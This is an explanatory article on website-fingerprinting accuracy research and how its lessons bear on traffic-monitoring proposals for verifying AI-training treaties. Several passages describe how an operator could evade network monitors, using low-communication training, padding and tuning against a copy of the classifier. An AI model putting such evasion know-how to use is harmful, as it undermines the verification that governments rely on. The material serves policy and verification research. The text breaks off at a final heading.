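# What website-fingerprinting research shows about the accuracy of traffic monitoring for AI treaties

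## How website fingerprinting works and what a treaty monitor would see

Website fingerprinting infers from encrypted traffic which website a person is visiting, without decrypting the traffic. An observer on the person's connection records the size, timing and direction of data packets and compares the record with examples made beforehand. Computer-security researchers have studied the technique mainly as a threat to privacy, especially for users of Tor, a volunteer-run network for anonymous browsing.

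The same kind of inference could help verify a treaty on AI training. Governments that agreed to limit the training of very large AI models would want to check that none of the others was secretly training one, but would be unwilling to share their own code or models. Measurements of data-center traffic reveal much less. If they were enough to distinguish training from other work, a treaty could rely partly on them, and the monitor's error rate would matter a great deal. Researchers have spent years studying how often website fingerprinting is wrong, and some of their early accuracy figures depended heavily on the test conditions.

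### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses a network in packets, which are short blocks with a header containing addresses and a payload containing content. HTTPS, the standard protocol for secure browsing, encrypts the content of a page but leaves the addresses readable. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts everything between the user and the VPN company's server, so an observer on the user's side can't see the destination, but the company can. Tor sends traffic through three relays, each of which removes one layer of encryption and can identify only the computers directly before and after it. Tor also splits the data into cells of 512 bytes, so the size of a single cell reveals nothing.

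Even when encrypted, a page with forty photographs needs more data than a page of text. The browser sends a request, the server answers with a burst of packets, and the browser then requests any other files the page needs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the features an observer can still use into six groups: packet timing, trace length, packet order, bursts, packet direction, and coarse totals such as bandwidth and duration. A user can obscure most of these with dummy packets, which take up bandwidth, or artificial delays, which slow the page.

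### From labelled traces to a guess

The attacker first draws up a list of sites, loads each one many times on their own computer over the same kind of connection the victim uses, and records the traffic. A trace is the recording of one page load, consisting of the sequence of packet sizes, times and directions. Because the attacker made the visits, they can label each trace with the site it came from.

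Next the attacker turns each trace into features, numbers that a program can compare. For many attacks, researchers chose these by hand, such as the number of outgoing packets, the length of the bursts, and the delay between the first request and the first reply. Other attacks give little more than the sequence of packet directions, written as +1 for outgoing and −1 for incoming, to a neural network, which learns useful patterns during training. Both methods produce a classifier, a program trained to label as many example traces correctly as possible. A fair test of the classifier uses traces that were not used in training.

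The attacker then records the victim's traffic somewhere between the victim and Tor's entry relay, for instance at the victim's internet provider, cuts it into traces and runs the classifier on each one. People open several pages at once, and Cui and colleagues point out that it is difficult to find where a trace begins and ends in continuous traffic, so some researchers resort to splitting it at gaps when nothing is sent. Data center traffic has even fewer natural boundaries, so a monitor there would have to divide a continuous recording into windows, short stretches that the classifier labels one at a time.

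The procedure assumes throughout that the victim's traffic looks like the traffic the attacker produced at home.

### The agreement, the operator and the verifier

Agreements to limit large training runs are so far only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. A common rule is a compute threshold. The agreement names an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, and requires monitoring of all chips that could together exceed it. Four of the eight proposals include measuring devices outside the chips, and five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency, meaning how much data the chips can exchange or how quickly it arrives.

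The operator, which many papers call the "prover", runs the data center and tells the verifier what workloads it runs there (the declared work). The verifier checks whether the operator keeps the agreement. Covert training is undeclared training that breaks the agreement. To look for it, the verifier installs network taps, devices that copy or measure the traffic on a link. Taps can cover only the data centers that the verifier knows about. Proposals for finding hidden data centers use satellite images, informants and chip tracking.

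The traffic a tap captures depends on where it is installed. Engineers call the links between a data center and the outside world "north-south" and the links inside it "east-west". The north-south links carry users' requests and the model's answers, along with administrators' logins and diagnostics. The east-west links connect the AI chips to one another and to storage, and they carry far more data. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center for the north-south links, and roughly 0.2 to 1.5% for optical taps on the east-west links.

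Inside a data center, incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than price. A tap on a high-level link misses traffic that stays below it, and chip makers are packing more and more chips into racks with copper wiring, which a simple optical splitter can't tap. Some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 chips below the network level that links clusters to each other. Cankaya notes that with taps only at that level, an entire frontier training run could finish without its traffic crossing a tap.

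### Why training leaves a pattern

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To train quickly, an operator runs many copies of the model and gives each a different share of the data. After every step, each copy has its own gradient, a list with one suggested adjustment per parameter. In the standard method, the copies must average these lists before the next step begins, so every few seconds each copy sends and receives about as much data as the model itself contains. Serving a model (running it to answer users, also called inference) doesn't require this exchange, because each copy receives its own requests and sends back its own answers.

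Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare the network traffic from training and serving Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 810 gigabytes. One training step took about 6.2 seconds, so a group of 128 chips holding one copy of the model has to send about 131 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount. For serving, they scale up a reported speed of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on 16 chips to 128 chips. At 17 bits per token, that is about 85 kilobytes per second, so the training figure is roughly 1.5 million times larger.

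Measurements on real machines support this. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) linked two servers with two AI chips each and recorded the traffic between them. Training averaged between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second, while serving averaged about 10 kilobytes per second in one comparison, roughly 100,000 times less. The exact ratio does not apply to a busy data center, because the cluster was very small and some of the serving tests ran at only one request every two seconds. But their separate estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, gives a similar ratio.

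The large gap between training and serving traffic appears only on the links between copies of a model. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is spread over dozens of chips or more, and those chips exchange data heavily during both training and serving. Permitted work can also produce bursts of traffic on the links between copies. In the same experiments, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model into memory produced a spike above the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

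Operators can also train with much less communication than the standard method uses. They can let copies of the model train separately for many steps before synchronising, and they can compress the data the copies exchange. Scher and Thiergart assume each technique cuts traffic a hundredfold, so the two together reduce the 131 gigabytes per second to about 13 megabytes per second. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that low-communication methods can make a single node's bandwidth indistinguishable from that of non-AI work.

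On the links that leave a building, a chatbot can produce more traffic than a training run. A run inside one building sends no gradients over those links, and even a run split between buildings may send less than a chatbot does. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips serving a chatbot puts out about 385,000 tokens per second. The usual format wraps each token in some 250 bytes of text, so the answers take up about 96 megabytes per second. That is 48 megabytes per second for every 128 chips, more than three times the low-communication training traffic in Scher and Thiergart's example. A verifier could not identify such training by volume alone. It would need finer features, much as website fingerprinting does, such as the fact that gradients flow about equally in both directions while a chatbot's answers flow mostly outwards.

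### What the tap proposals ask for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps as one of six layers of verification. The other five are security features in the chips, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. The layers are meant to verify rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months, and the paper considers two places for the taps.

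Taps on individual chips would reveal the most about what the chips do, but they would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary connections, some of them in the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues call installing them very difficult. Taps between servers would reveal less, but they would face traffic on the order of 100 gigabytes per second and more open standards. At either level, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it would have to sample at random or process the data on the spot.

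In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, the taps log random samples of all data entering or leaving the chips, including the small programs the chips execute. Trusted computers then re-run some of these programs and check that the cluster ran only the declared code. Baker and colleagues call this last analysis "an unsolved problem". It also needs readable data, so the operator must either leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys under controlled conditions. They outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, but they expect that an operator could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. Even then, they think off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

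They list "workload classification", which uses coarse measurements such as power draw to tell training from serving, as a supplementary mechanism rather than a full layer of their scheme. It yields too little detail to verify a rule that bans one sort of training and allows another. Traffic monitoring has the same limitation. A compute threshold concerns the size of a training run, and a window of traffic that looks like training could come from a small model that is permitted.

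Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about coarse measurements, under some conditions. One of their proposals would cap bandwidth. Groups of 128 chips would keep their fast internal connections, but each group's link to the outside would carry only about 1 megabit per second, which is enough for tokens but about a hundred times too slow for their example of low-communication training. Loading the Llama model through such a link would take about 75 days, so a switch would allow short periods of high bandwidth. The cap would prevent training without inferring anything from the traffic.

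Their other proposal is much closer to fingerprinting. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that a permitted workload was running, and record network activity, power draw and similar signals while it ran. A classifier trained on these recordings would later check whether the chips still behaved in the approved way, and inspectors would return if it found a mismatch. The labelled examples would come from the monitored machines themselves, an advantage that a website fingerprinter seldom has.

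Scher and Thiergart rate both mechanisms as highly feasible within two years, and a summary table in their report gives less than one year for the bandwidth cap. These are rough estimates of how soon someone could put the mechanisms in place. Scher and Thiergart do not know how much one workload's signature varies over time, leave the classifier's performance to future work, and point out that the earlier successes in classifying workloads did not involve an adversary.

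### Reading content and inferring from metadata

Most tap proposals do not rely on guessing an activity from the shape of encrypted traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin distinguish bandwidth limits, which use only the amount and rate of communication, from taps, which usually collect the content. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device at the edge of the data center that computes a hash of everything passing in or out. A hash is a short code that in practice only the original data can reproduce. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. The word "fingerprinting" in the title refers to these hashes, so the error rates of website fingerprinting do not apply to this proposal.

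They do matter for a verifier who can see only sizes, times, directions and volumes. It is uncertain how often a verifier would be this limited, even on the outside links. Cankaya writes that traffic at the facility's boundary is often already readable, because providers decrypt users' connections before they reach it. By contrast, Cankaya and colleagues describe packets that arrive at the boundary encrypted and become readable only at a gateway inside, where they would put their device. Much traffic inside the data center is unencrypted today, but Cankaya expects NVIDIA's security features to make encrypted connections between chips more common. An operator might also refuse to share keys, or agree only to meters that never access the content.

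### The roles reversed

Website-fingerprinting research treats the observer as an attacker and the person being observed as the victim. A treaty monitor is authorized to observe, and any wrongdoing would be by the monitored party. The method is the same, but several of the conditions for using it change.

| | Website fingerprinting | Treaty monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | An attacker on the user's connection | A verifier, with taps that the operator has accepted |
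| Observed party | A private user | The operator, a state or a large company |
| Activity sought | A visit to a site on the attacker's list | Covert training |
| Unit judged | Usually the trace of one page load | A window cut from a continuous recording |
| Source of labelled examples | The attacker's own visits to the sites | Test clusters, or permitted work under inspection; no genuine covert runs |
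| Control over the traffic | The user runs standard software and may switch on a defence | The operator chooses the code, the hardware and the schedule |
| Price of hiding | Slower pages and extra data | Slower or costlier training, which a state may accept |
| After a positive result | The attacker seldom learns whether it was right | The verifier can ask for code or an inspection |

This reversal means that a study in which a defence works well is bad news for the verifier. The dummy packets and delays that protect a Tor user's privacy can also help an operator evade monitoring. The operator has far more freedom than the Tor user, because it owns every machine that produces the traffic and can test disguises against a copy of the classifier until one works.

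The verifier also has advantages. It can inspect the cabling, and the agreement can require the operator to keep declared work regular enough to recognise. It can also follow up a suspicious window of traffic, so a false alarm need not lead to an accusation. But each follow-up takes inspectors' time and some of the operator's patience, so the number of initial false alarms still matters.

### How to count the errors

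Suppose a verifier tests a detector on 1,000 windows and already knows which 100 of them contain covert training.

| | Covert training | Permitted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 cases, 100 of which are real instances of what it is looking for. It flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 innocent cases. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, here 10%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 90 out of 135, or about 67%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so the precision measured in a test with many violations does not apply where violations are rare.

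The detector's accuracy, the share of all windows it classifies correctly, is 94.5% in the table. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same windows.

All these figures also depend on what kinds of activity the test includes. In a closed world, every trace belongs to a class the researchers used to train the classifier. For example, they might train it on a hundred sites and have the simulated victim visit only those hundred. An open world also includes activity outside the training classes. Real browsing is an open world, and so is a working data center, where engineers start new kinds of jobs all the time. A closed-world test cannot show how the classifier would handle those new jobs.

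## Laboratory tests in a closed world and why they score so high

Some of the highest accuracy figures in website fingerprinting come from closed-world tests. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) reported a classifier that named the right site for 98.3% of Tor page loads. Random guessing among the 95 sites in the test would have been right about 1% of the time. The test's design accounts for part of the classifier's accuracy.

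### From automated browser to accuracy figure

Sirinam and Juarez began with the 100 most popular sites on the Alexa ranking and collected traffic on ten low-end computers on a university campus. One program opened each site's home page 1,250 times in the real Tor Browser, and another saved the packets of each visit separately. Each computer loaded one page at a time and worked through the list in batches of 25 visits per site, so each site's recordings covered a longer period and included some of the changes to its page.

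They then threw away traces with fewer than 50 packets or with traffic in only one direction, and kept only the sites that still had at least 1,000 good visits. That left 95 sites and 95,000 traces. They reduced each trace to the directions of its first 5,000 cells and padded shorter traces with zeros.

The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a design from image recognition. It slides small filters along the sequence, so it can detect a distinctive pattern wherever it occurs. Sirinam and Juarez used 80% of the traces to train the network, 10% to check and adjust it, and 10% to measure its accuracy.

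Five older attacks scored between 92.3% and 97.3% on the same traces. Their designs differ considerably, which suggests that the task was fairly easy. More data also helped. Most of the older attacks scored 2 to 4 points higher here than in their original tests, which usually used about 90 examples per site.

For an open-world test, Sirinam and Juarez added less popular background sites from the Alexa top 50,000. They trained the classifier on 900 traces from each of the 95 monitored sites and one trace from each of 20,000 background sites. The test set contained 9,500 other visits to the monitored sites and one visit to each of 20,000 new background sites. The classifier flagged 95.7% of the monitored visits and 0.7% of the background visits.

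This is a much stronger result than the closed-world figure, because the classifier had to reject sites that were not in its training data. But the background traffic was cleaner than real browsing. The same crawler had loaded every page, and Sirinam and Juarez had removed blank pages, error messages and CAPTCHAs. About a third of the test visits went to monitored sites, a far higher share than an observer of ordinary users could expect.

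### How many classes, and which ones

Classifying traffic is easier when there are two possible activities than when there are a hundred. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifiers on tasks of different sizes. One was ET-BERT, a neural network that other researchers had pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled traffic. Zhao and colleagues left the pretrained part unchanged and trained only a small final part for each task.

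| Task | Number of classes | ET-BERT's accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN or no VPN | 2 | 84.7% | 50% |
| Type of service, such as chat or video | 6 | 71.7% | 17% |
| Application, first dataset | 16 | 59.2% | 6% |
| Application, second dataset (half of it malware) | 20 | 84.9% | 5% |
| Website | 120 | 10.9% | 0.8% |

These scores are for single packets, which carry much less information than a whole page load, so they are not comparable with the Tor figures, though they can be compared with each other. Accuracy falls as classes are added to the first dataset, but the choice of classes can matter more than their number, since 20 applications in the second dataset were easier to tell apart than six types of service in the first.

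Website fingerprinting has the same problem. Most researchers tested on home pages, which differ a lot from site to site. Pages within one site share many of their files and usually produce less traffic than home pages. In *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (2014), Miller, Huang and colleagues tested an existing classifier on such pages and measured 60% accuracy. Other researchers had measured 97.2% for the same classifier on home pages. Some of that gap comes from other differences between the two tests, including the browser cache.

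A test of a treaty detector could be similarly easy. Standard training sends far more data between servers than serving a model does, so almost any classifier would score near 100% on a test that contained only those two activities. That score would show little about how well the classifier can tell training from permitted work that also moves a lot of data.

### One browser, one page and an empty cache

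A laboratory dataset also holds constant many things that vary between real users. In the Deep Fingerprinting data, one version of the browser loaded one home page at a time from one campus, and each trace began and ended with the visit. Sirinam and Juarez acknowledge that their crawler does not behave like a person. They had little information for modeling real behavior because Tor keeps no statistics on what its users do. Almost every other dataset in the field was collected using the same simple routine.

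Knowing where each page load begins and ends helps the classifier a lot. Miller and colleagues observed in 2014 that every attack so far had assumed a single browser tab and page loads that were easy to separate. Sirinam and Juarez make a similar assumption, and point out that an attacker can easily isolate one site's traffic only by running the Tor relay the user connects to. Anyone listening on the line between the user and that relay gets all the user's Tor traffic mixed together in one encrypted connection.

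A browser keeps copies of downloaded files in a cache, so a second visit to a site produces less traffic than the first. Cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser, can change what the site sends. If the attacker and the simulated victim both start with an empty cache and no cookies, their traffic will be more alike than it would be in practice.

Miller and colleagues measured how much this matters. They recorded 463,125 page loads from ten websites, including health-care providers, banks and video services, under four sets of conditions:

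| Mode | Cache | Virtual machine | Websites visited on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | New one after every 75 page loads | One |
| 2 | On | New one after every 75 page loads | One |
| 3 | On | Same one throughout | One |
| 4 | On | Same one throughout | All ten |

They then trained four attacks on traffic from one mode and tested them on traffic from the same mode or another. Turning on the cache for both training and testing changed accuracy by up to 10%. Attacks generally did 5 to 10 percentage points better when the training and test traffic came from the same cookie setup. The most realistic combination was to train in mode 2 or 3 and test in mode 4, which comes closest to a real user. The accuracy of the worst-affected attack fell from 68% when trained and tested in mode 1 to 51% in this combination. Visits to other websites contributed little to the drop.

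Assuming an empty cache is fair for Tor users, because privacy tools often disable caching and start each session clean. For ordinary encrypted browsing, the assumption makes the attack look more accurate than it is. Recordings from a data center could have a similar bias if they all began just after a job was launched, when the chips are still loading the model and the first data.

Another assumption raised the score of Miller and colleagues' own attack, which reached 90%, against 60% for the best earlier attack they tried. Their attack scored 71% when it judged each page load on its own. The rest of the gain came from a model of which pages link to which that assumes the user moves through the site only by following its links. That assumption fails when a user arrives at a page from a bookmark or a search engine.

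### When a classifier learns the recording

Some tests let the classifier find the right answer without recognising the activity, which is a worse fault than unrealistic conditions. Data leakage occurs when a classifier gets information in the test that it would not have in real use. It often leads to shortcut learning, in which the classifier relies on a clue that happens to match the right label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the activity.

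In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences, including four on website fingerprinting. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a model is trained with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. In more than half of the papers, the evaluation was at least partly limited to laboratory tests.

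They also repeated some published experiments to see how much the pitfalls affected the results. In one, they mixed harmless apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese app stores, and a well-known detector found 96.4% of the malware. When they took both kinds of app from Google Play, it found 84.6%, although its accuracy only fell from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com was one of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from.

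Arp and colleagues also tested programs that identify who wrote a piece of code by its style. The data came from a programming contest, where many entrants paste the same template into every answer. When the researchers deleted the unused template code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% or 7% below the original figure. The programmers' style contained enough information to identify them, but the original classifiers had relied on the template because it was easier to use.

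Their example from intrusion detection is closest to a treaty monitor because it uses one continuous recording, which covers 119 minutes on a small network. Malware begins to spread after 74 minutes, and all normal activity seems to stop at that moment. A deep-learning detector that computes 115 features for every packet caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Arp and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that counted packets over ten seconds, and the rule caught 99.6%. Anyone who presents a complex detector for covert training should compare it with an equally crude rule, such as a limit on traffic volume.

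In research on encrypted traffic, a common leak between training and test sets occurs when researchers shuffle all their packets before splitting them. Most connections then have packets in both sets. When two computers open a connection, each picks a random starting number and counts up from it as it sends data, so packets from the same connection carry similar numbers. The classifier can use these numbers to match a test packet to training packets from the same connection and copy their label.

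*SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of classifiers that read raw packet data, found that none of the studies it listed had hidden these numbers. Many of the classifiers also read the part of a connection's opening that contains the server's name, which browsers often send unencrypted. Researchers often use that same name to label the data. Some standard datasets had an even more basic flaw. In ISCXVPN2016, a popular collection for testing classifiers on encrypted traffic, 98.9% of the sessions showed none of the usual encryption protocols.

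Earlier papers had reported accuracies of up to 98% for pretrained classifiers. Zhao and colleagues tested five of these classifiers on traffic from 120 websites, and removed the packet-level leak by keeping each connection entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Accuracy was between 28% and 44%, even after they retrained each entire network for the task. That is still far better than guessing, so the traffic still contained some information about which website was visited. But a simpler classifier without pretraining did better than all five.

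Deep Fingerprinting does not have this leak, because it classifies whole page loads and uses only the directions of packets. *FlowCLIP* (2026) warns that even a random split of whole connections can put nearly identical samples in both the training and test sets.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, showed this with a classifier that received only packet sizes, directions and times, plus totals for each connection. A treaty monitor without access to content would have much the same information. Their first dataset has 75 recordings from a commercial 5G network, each of a single application, and the classifier had to identify the type of service. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 and gives every class equal weight. The classifier scored 0.992 when they split the connections at random, but 0.567 when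 they kept each recording on one side of the split.

They also trained a simple classifier on only the identifier of the recording. It scored 0.983 with the random split and exactly zero when recordings were kept whole, so a program could score very well on the random split by learning only which recording a connection came from.

Leakage may not explain the entire drop from 0.992 to 0.567. Some applications appear in only one or two recordings, so the stricter split sometimes left an application out of the training set. The classifier then had to recognise that application's type of service after training only on other applications, which is harder regardless of leakage.

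On a second dataset, a month of traffic from a national research network, the classifier scored 0.781 with a random split and 0.780 when each day's traffic went entirely into either the training set or the test set. Its score fell to 0.588 only when the test set contained servers that were absent from the training set. Sharma and colleagues conclude that researchers should check which identifiers predict the label before choosing how to split the data.

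### A closed world of training runs

Suppose that a research team records the network traffic of AI training, AI serving and a few scientific programs, such as weather simulations, and trains a classifier to tell the three apart. This is a closed world with three classes. The classifier has to assign every window to one of them, including windows from work that fits none. A real AI cluster also runs several other kinds of work:

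| Other work on the cluster | Traffic it would probably produce | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | The same exchange of gradients as in a large run, but for a shorter time and on fewer chips | Permitted work looks like a violation |
| Evaluation of models on test questions | Similar to serving, but in dense batches and without the daily rhythm of human users | The classifier may treat the unfamiliar rhythm as a scientific program |
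| Data processing | Long, heavy transfers to and from storage | High volume looks like training |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores | Phases that resemble serving, followed by updates that resemble training | A covert run passes as serving for part of the time |
| Faults and restarts | Silence, then a burst as the chips reload a saved model | The silence hides a training run, or the burst looks like one |

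Some of these mistakes would raise the false-positive rate and others would lower recall, so the team could not correct its closed-world score by subtracting a fixed amount. It would have to record traffic from the missing kinds of work and test the classifier on it.

The way the team splits its recordings could inflate the score further. Suppose it has 20 ten-hour runs, ten of training and ten of permitted work. Cut into one-minute windows, each run yields 600, for a total of 12,000. If the team puts a random 80% of the windows into the training set, that set will contain about 480 windows from every run, and the test set will contain the other 120.

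Neighbouring windows are very similar. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, one training step took about six seconds, so each one-minute window would contain about ten almost identical steps. Each run also has its own traits, such as the size of the model, the number of chips and how often it saves its progress. A classifier can memorise these traits for 20 runs, along with each run's label.

Suppose, using invented percentages, the classifier recognises the run in 95% of the test windows and labels all of those correctly. In the other 5%, it has to rely on general signs of training, which give the right label 70% of the time. Its test accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 98.5%. On a new run, the memorised quirks don't help, and accuracy falls to about 70%. It could fall further if the new run resembled a memorised run with the other label. The team could not detect this problem from its test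 results.

Putting each run entirely in either the training set or the test set removes this error and makes clear how small the dataset is. If the team sets aside four of its 20 runs for testing, it has 2,400 test windows but only four independent cases. A detector that judges 70% of new runs correctly would get all four right about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of high accuracy.

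Splitting the recordings by whole runs is not enough if all the recordings of AI training came from one cluster and all those of permitted work from another. The classifier could then learn to recognise the cluster, and no way of splitting the recordings would expose this. The check that Sharma and colleagues propose would reveal the problem in advance, because the cluster's name alone would predict every label. The team would then need to record both kinds of work on each cluster and test the classifier on a cluster left out of the training set.

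## What rare violations do to precision

A well-designed test that holds back whole runs and includes the usual kinds of permitted work can reliably measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate. But a verifier who has just received a flag needs to know the detector's precision, which also depends on how common violations are.

### Bayes' rule and the base-rate fallacy

Suppose a detector judges N cases. Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. There are bN violations, of which the detector flags RbN, and (1 − b)N innocent cases, of which it flags F(1 − b)N. Precision is the violations' share of all the flags. N cancels out, which leaves:

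precision = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b))

This form of Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given a violation, which researchers can measure in a test, into the probability of a violation given a flag. When violations are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, and precision depends mostly on the ratio of F to b. If F is ten times b, more than nine flags in ten are false even when recall is perfect.

People often leave out the base rate when they estimate such probabilities, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's 2000 computer-security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore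 has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, but keeping recall perfect and raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%.

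At that last rate, the installation's single security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention long before false alarms became that frequent. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and large ships. He inferred from these that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

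Several of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his example, though a few came close to what he required. He also doubted some of the better figures. In one large evaluation, the detectors missed many new kinds of attack but raised no more false alarms than before. Axelsson suspected this was because the innocent traffic had not changed between training and testing. More than two decades later, Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that security researchers still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

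### Wang's r-precision

Many website-fingerprinting researchers calculated precision by counting the flags in their own test set, where monitored and unmonitored visits were often about equally common. The result applies only to a user who makes half of their visits to monitored pages. In 2020, Wang, in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, proposed a measure that makes this assumption explicit. Wang defined r as the number of visits to unmonitored pages for every visit to a monitored page, so the base rate is 1/(1 + r). The precision at a given r, or r-precision, is:

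π_r = R_TP / (R_TP + R_WP + r × R_FP)

R_TP is recall, R_FP is the false-positive rate, and R_WP is the share of monitored visits that the classifier assigns to the wrong monitored page. Wrong-page mistakes happen only on monitored visits, so r does not multiply R_WP. A treaty detector that only decides whether a window contains covert training can't make this mistake, so R_WP is zero and the formula is the same as Bayes' rule above.

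Wang tested seven existing attacks on Tor traffic from 100 popular pages, each visited 200 times, and 80,000 other pages, each visited once. Deep Fingerprinting did best, with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Its precision would be 0.995 if visits to the other pages were as common as visits to the popular ones (r = 1), the figure earlier papers would have reported, but only 0.14 if they were 1,000 times as common (r = 1,000).

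To improve on this, Wang added a check that discards doubtful flags. It worked best with k-fingerprinting, an older attack that uses 1,000 decision trees. When the classifier flags traffic as a monitored page, the check scores how well the traffic matches the three next-best candidates, on a scale where the best match scores 1. It rejects the flag if those three scores average more than 0.08.

| Attack | Precision at r = 20 | Precision at r = 1,000 |
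|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| k-fingerprinting, original | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| k-fingerprinting with Wang's check | at least 0.96 | at least 0.86 |

The check reduced recall from about 0.9 to about 0.4. Wang considered that a good trade, because an observer can't act on flags that are mostly wrong, and people who return to a page give the observer more chances to catch them.

The figures in the last row are lower bounds because the improved attack produced no false positives on the 80,000 unmonitored pages. By the statistical method Wang used, that result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as about 1 in 21,000, which would matter a great deal if monitored visits were even rarer.

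Wang's result also depended on how different the pages were. When both the monitored and the unmonitored pages came from Wikipedia, precision at r = 1,000 was only 0.008, even with the check.

Wang collected browser histories from volunteers to find realistic values of r. For 100 popular pages, r ranged from 14 to 33 when repeat visits within a session counted once. For 100 pages that some countries ban, r ranged from 274 to 2,534 in three of the histories. In the fourth, r was 54,338 because that person had visited such a page only once.

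Precision has to be read together with r, which researchers now often report. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) reports a precision of 0.956 at r = 10 on genuine Tor background traffic. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) reports a best precision of 0.363 at r = 5 on a different collection of traffic. If monitored visits were rarer, at r = 1,000, even the higher figure would fall to about 0.18, assuming all the wrong flags in that test came from unmonitored visits.

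### How large a world a detector can handle

Wang's formula can also be solved for the number of innocent cases. In 2025, Walsh, Barton and Kölsch, in *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, did this for an observer who wants to recognise 60 monitored videos on a platform that hosts many others. They assumed that users choose videos at random, each with the same probability. The largest number of unmonitored videos at which the observer can keep a given precision is then:

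60 × (R / F) × (1 / precision − 1)

At a recall of 0.5, their lowest false-positive rates were 0.0000008 for ordinary HTTPS traffic and 0.0000063 for Tor. The table gives the resulting limits in millions of videos.

| Recall | Precision | HTTPS | Tor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 337.5 | 42.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 13.5 | less than 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | less than 0.1 |

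Walsh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that Vimeo hosted about 150 million videos of at least four minutes in 2023. With that many videos, the HTTPS classifier would detect half of the views of monitored videos, and four out of five of its flags would be wrong.

These limits are extrapolations from a test with 64,000 unmonitored videos. Walsh and colleagues averaged the results of 20 trials, so an HTTPS false-positive rate of 0.0000008 corresponds to about one false positive across all 20 trials. A second false positive would have halved the limits for HTTPS at that recall. The assumption that all videos are equally popular is also unrealistic. On YouTube, less than 4% of videos get almost 94% of the views, so the base rate for a particular set of monitored videos could be far higher or lower than the one in the formula.

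As a treaty expanded, it could run into the same limit. If more countries joined and the number of covert runs stayed the same, the verifier would have more innocent clusters to watch for each violation, so precision would fall.

### A treaty monitor with published error rates

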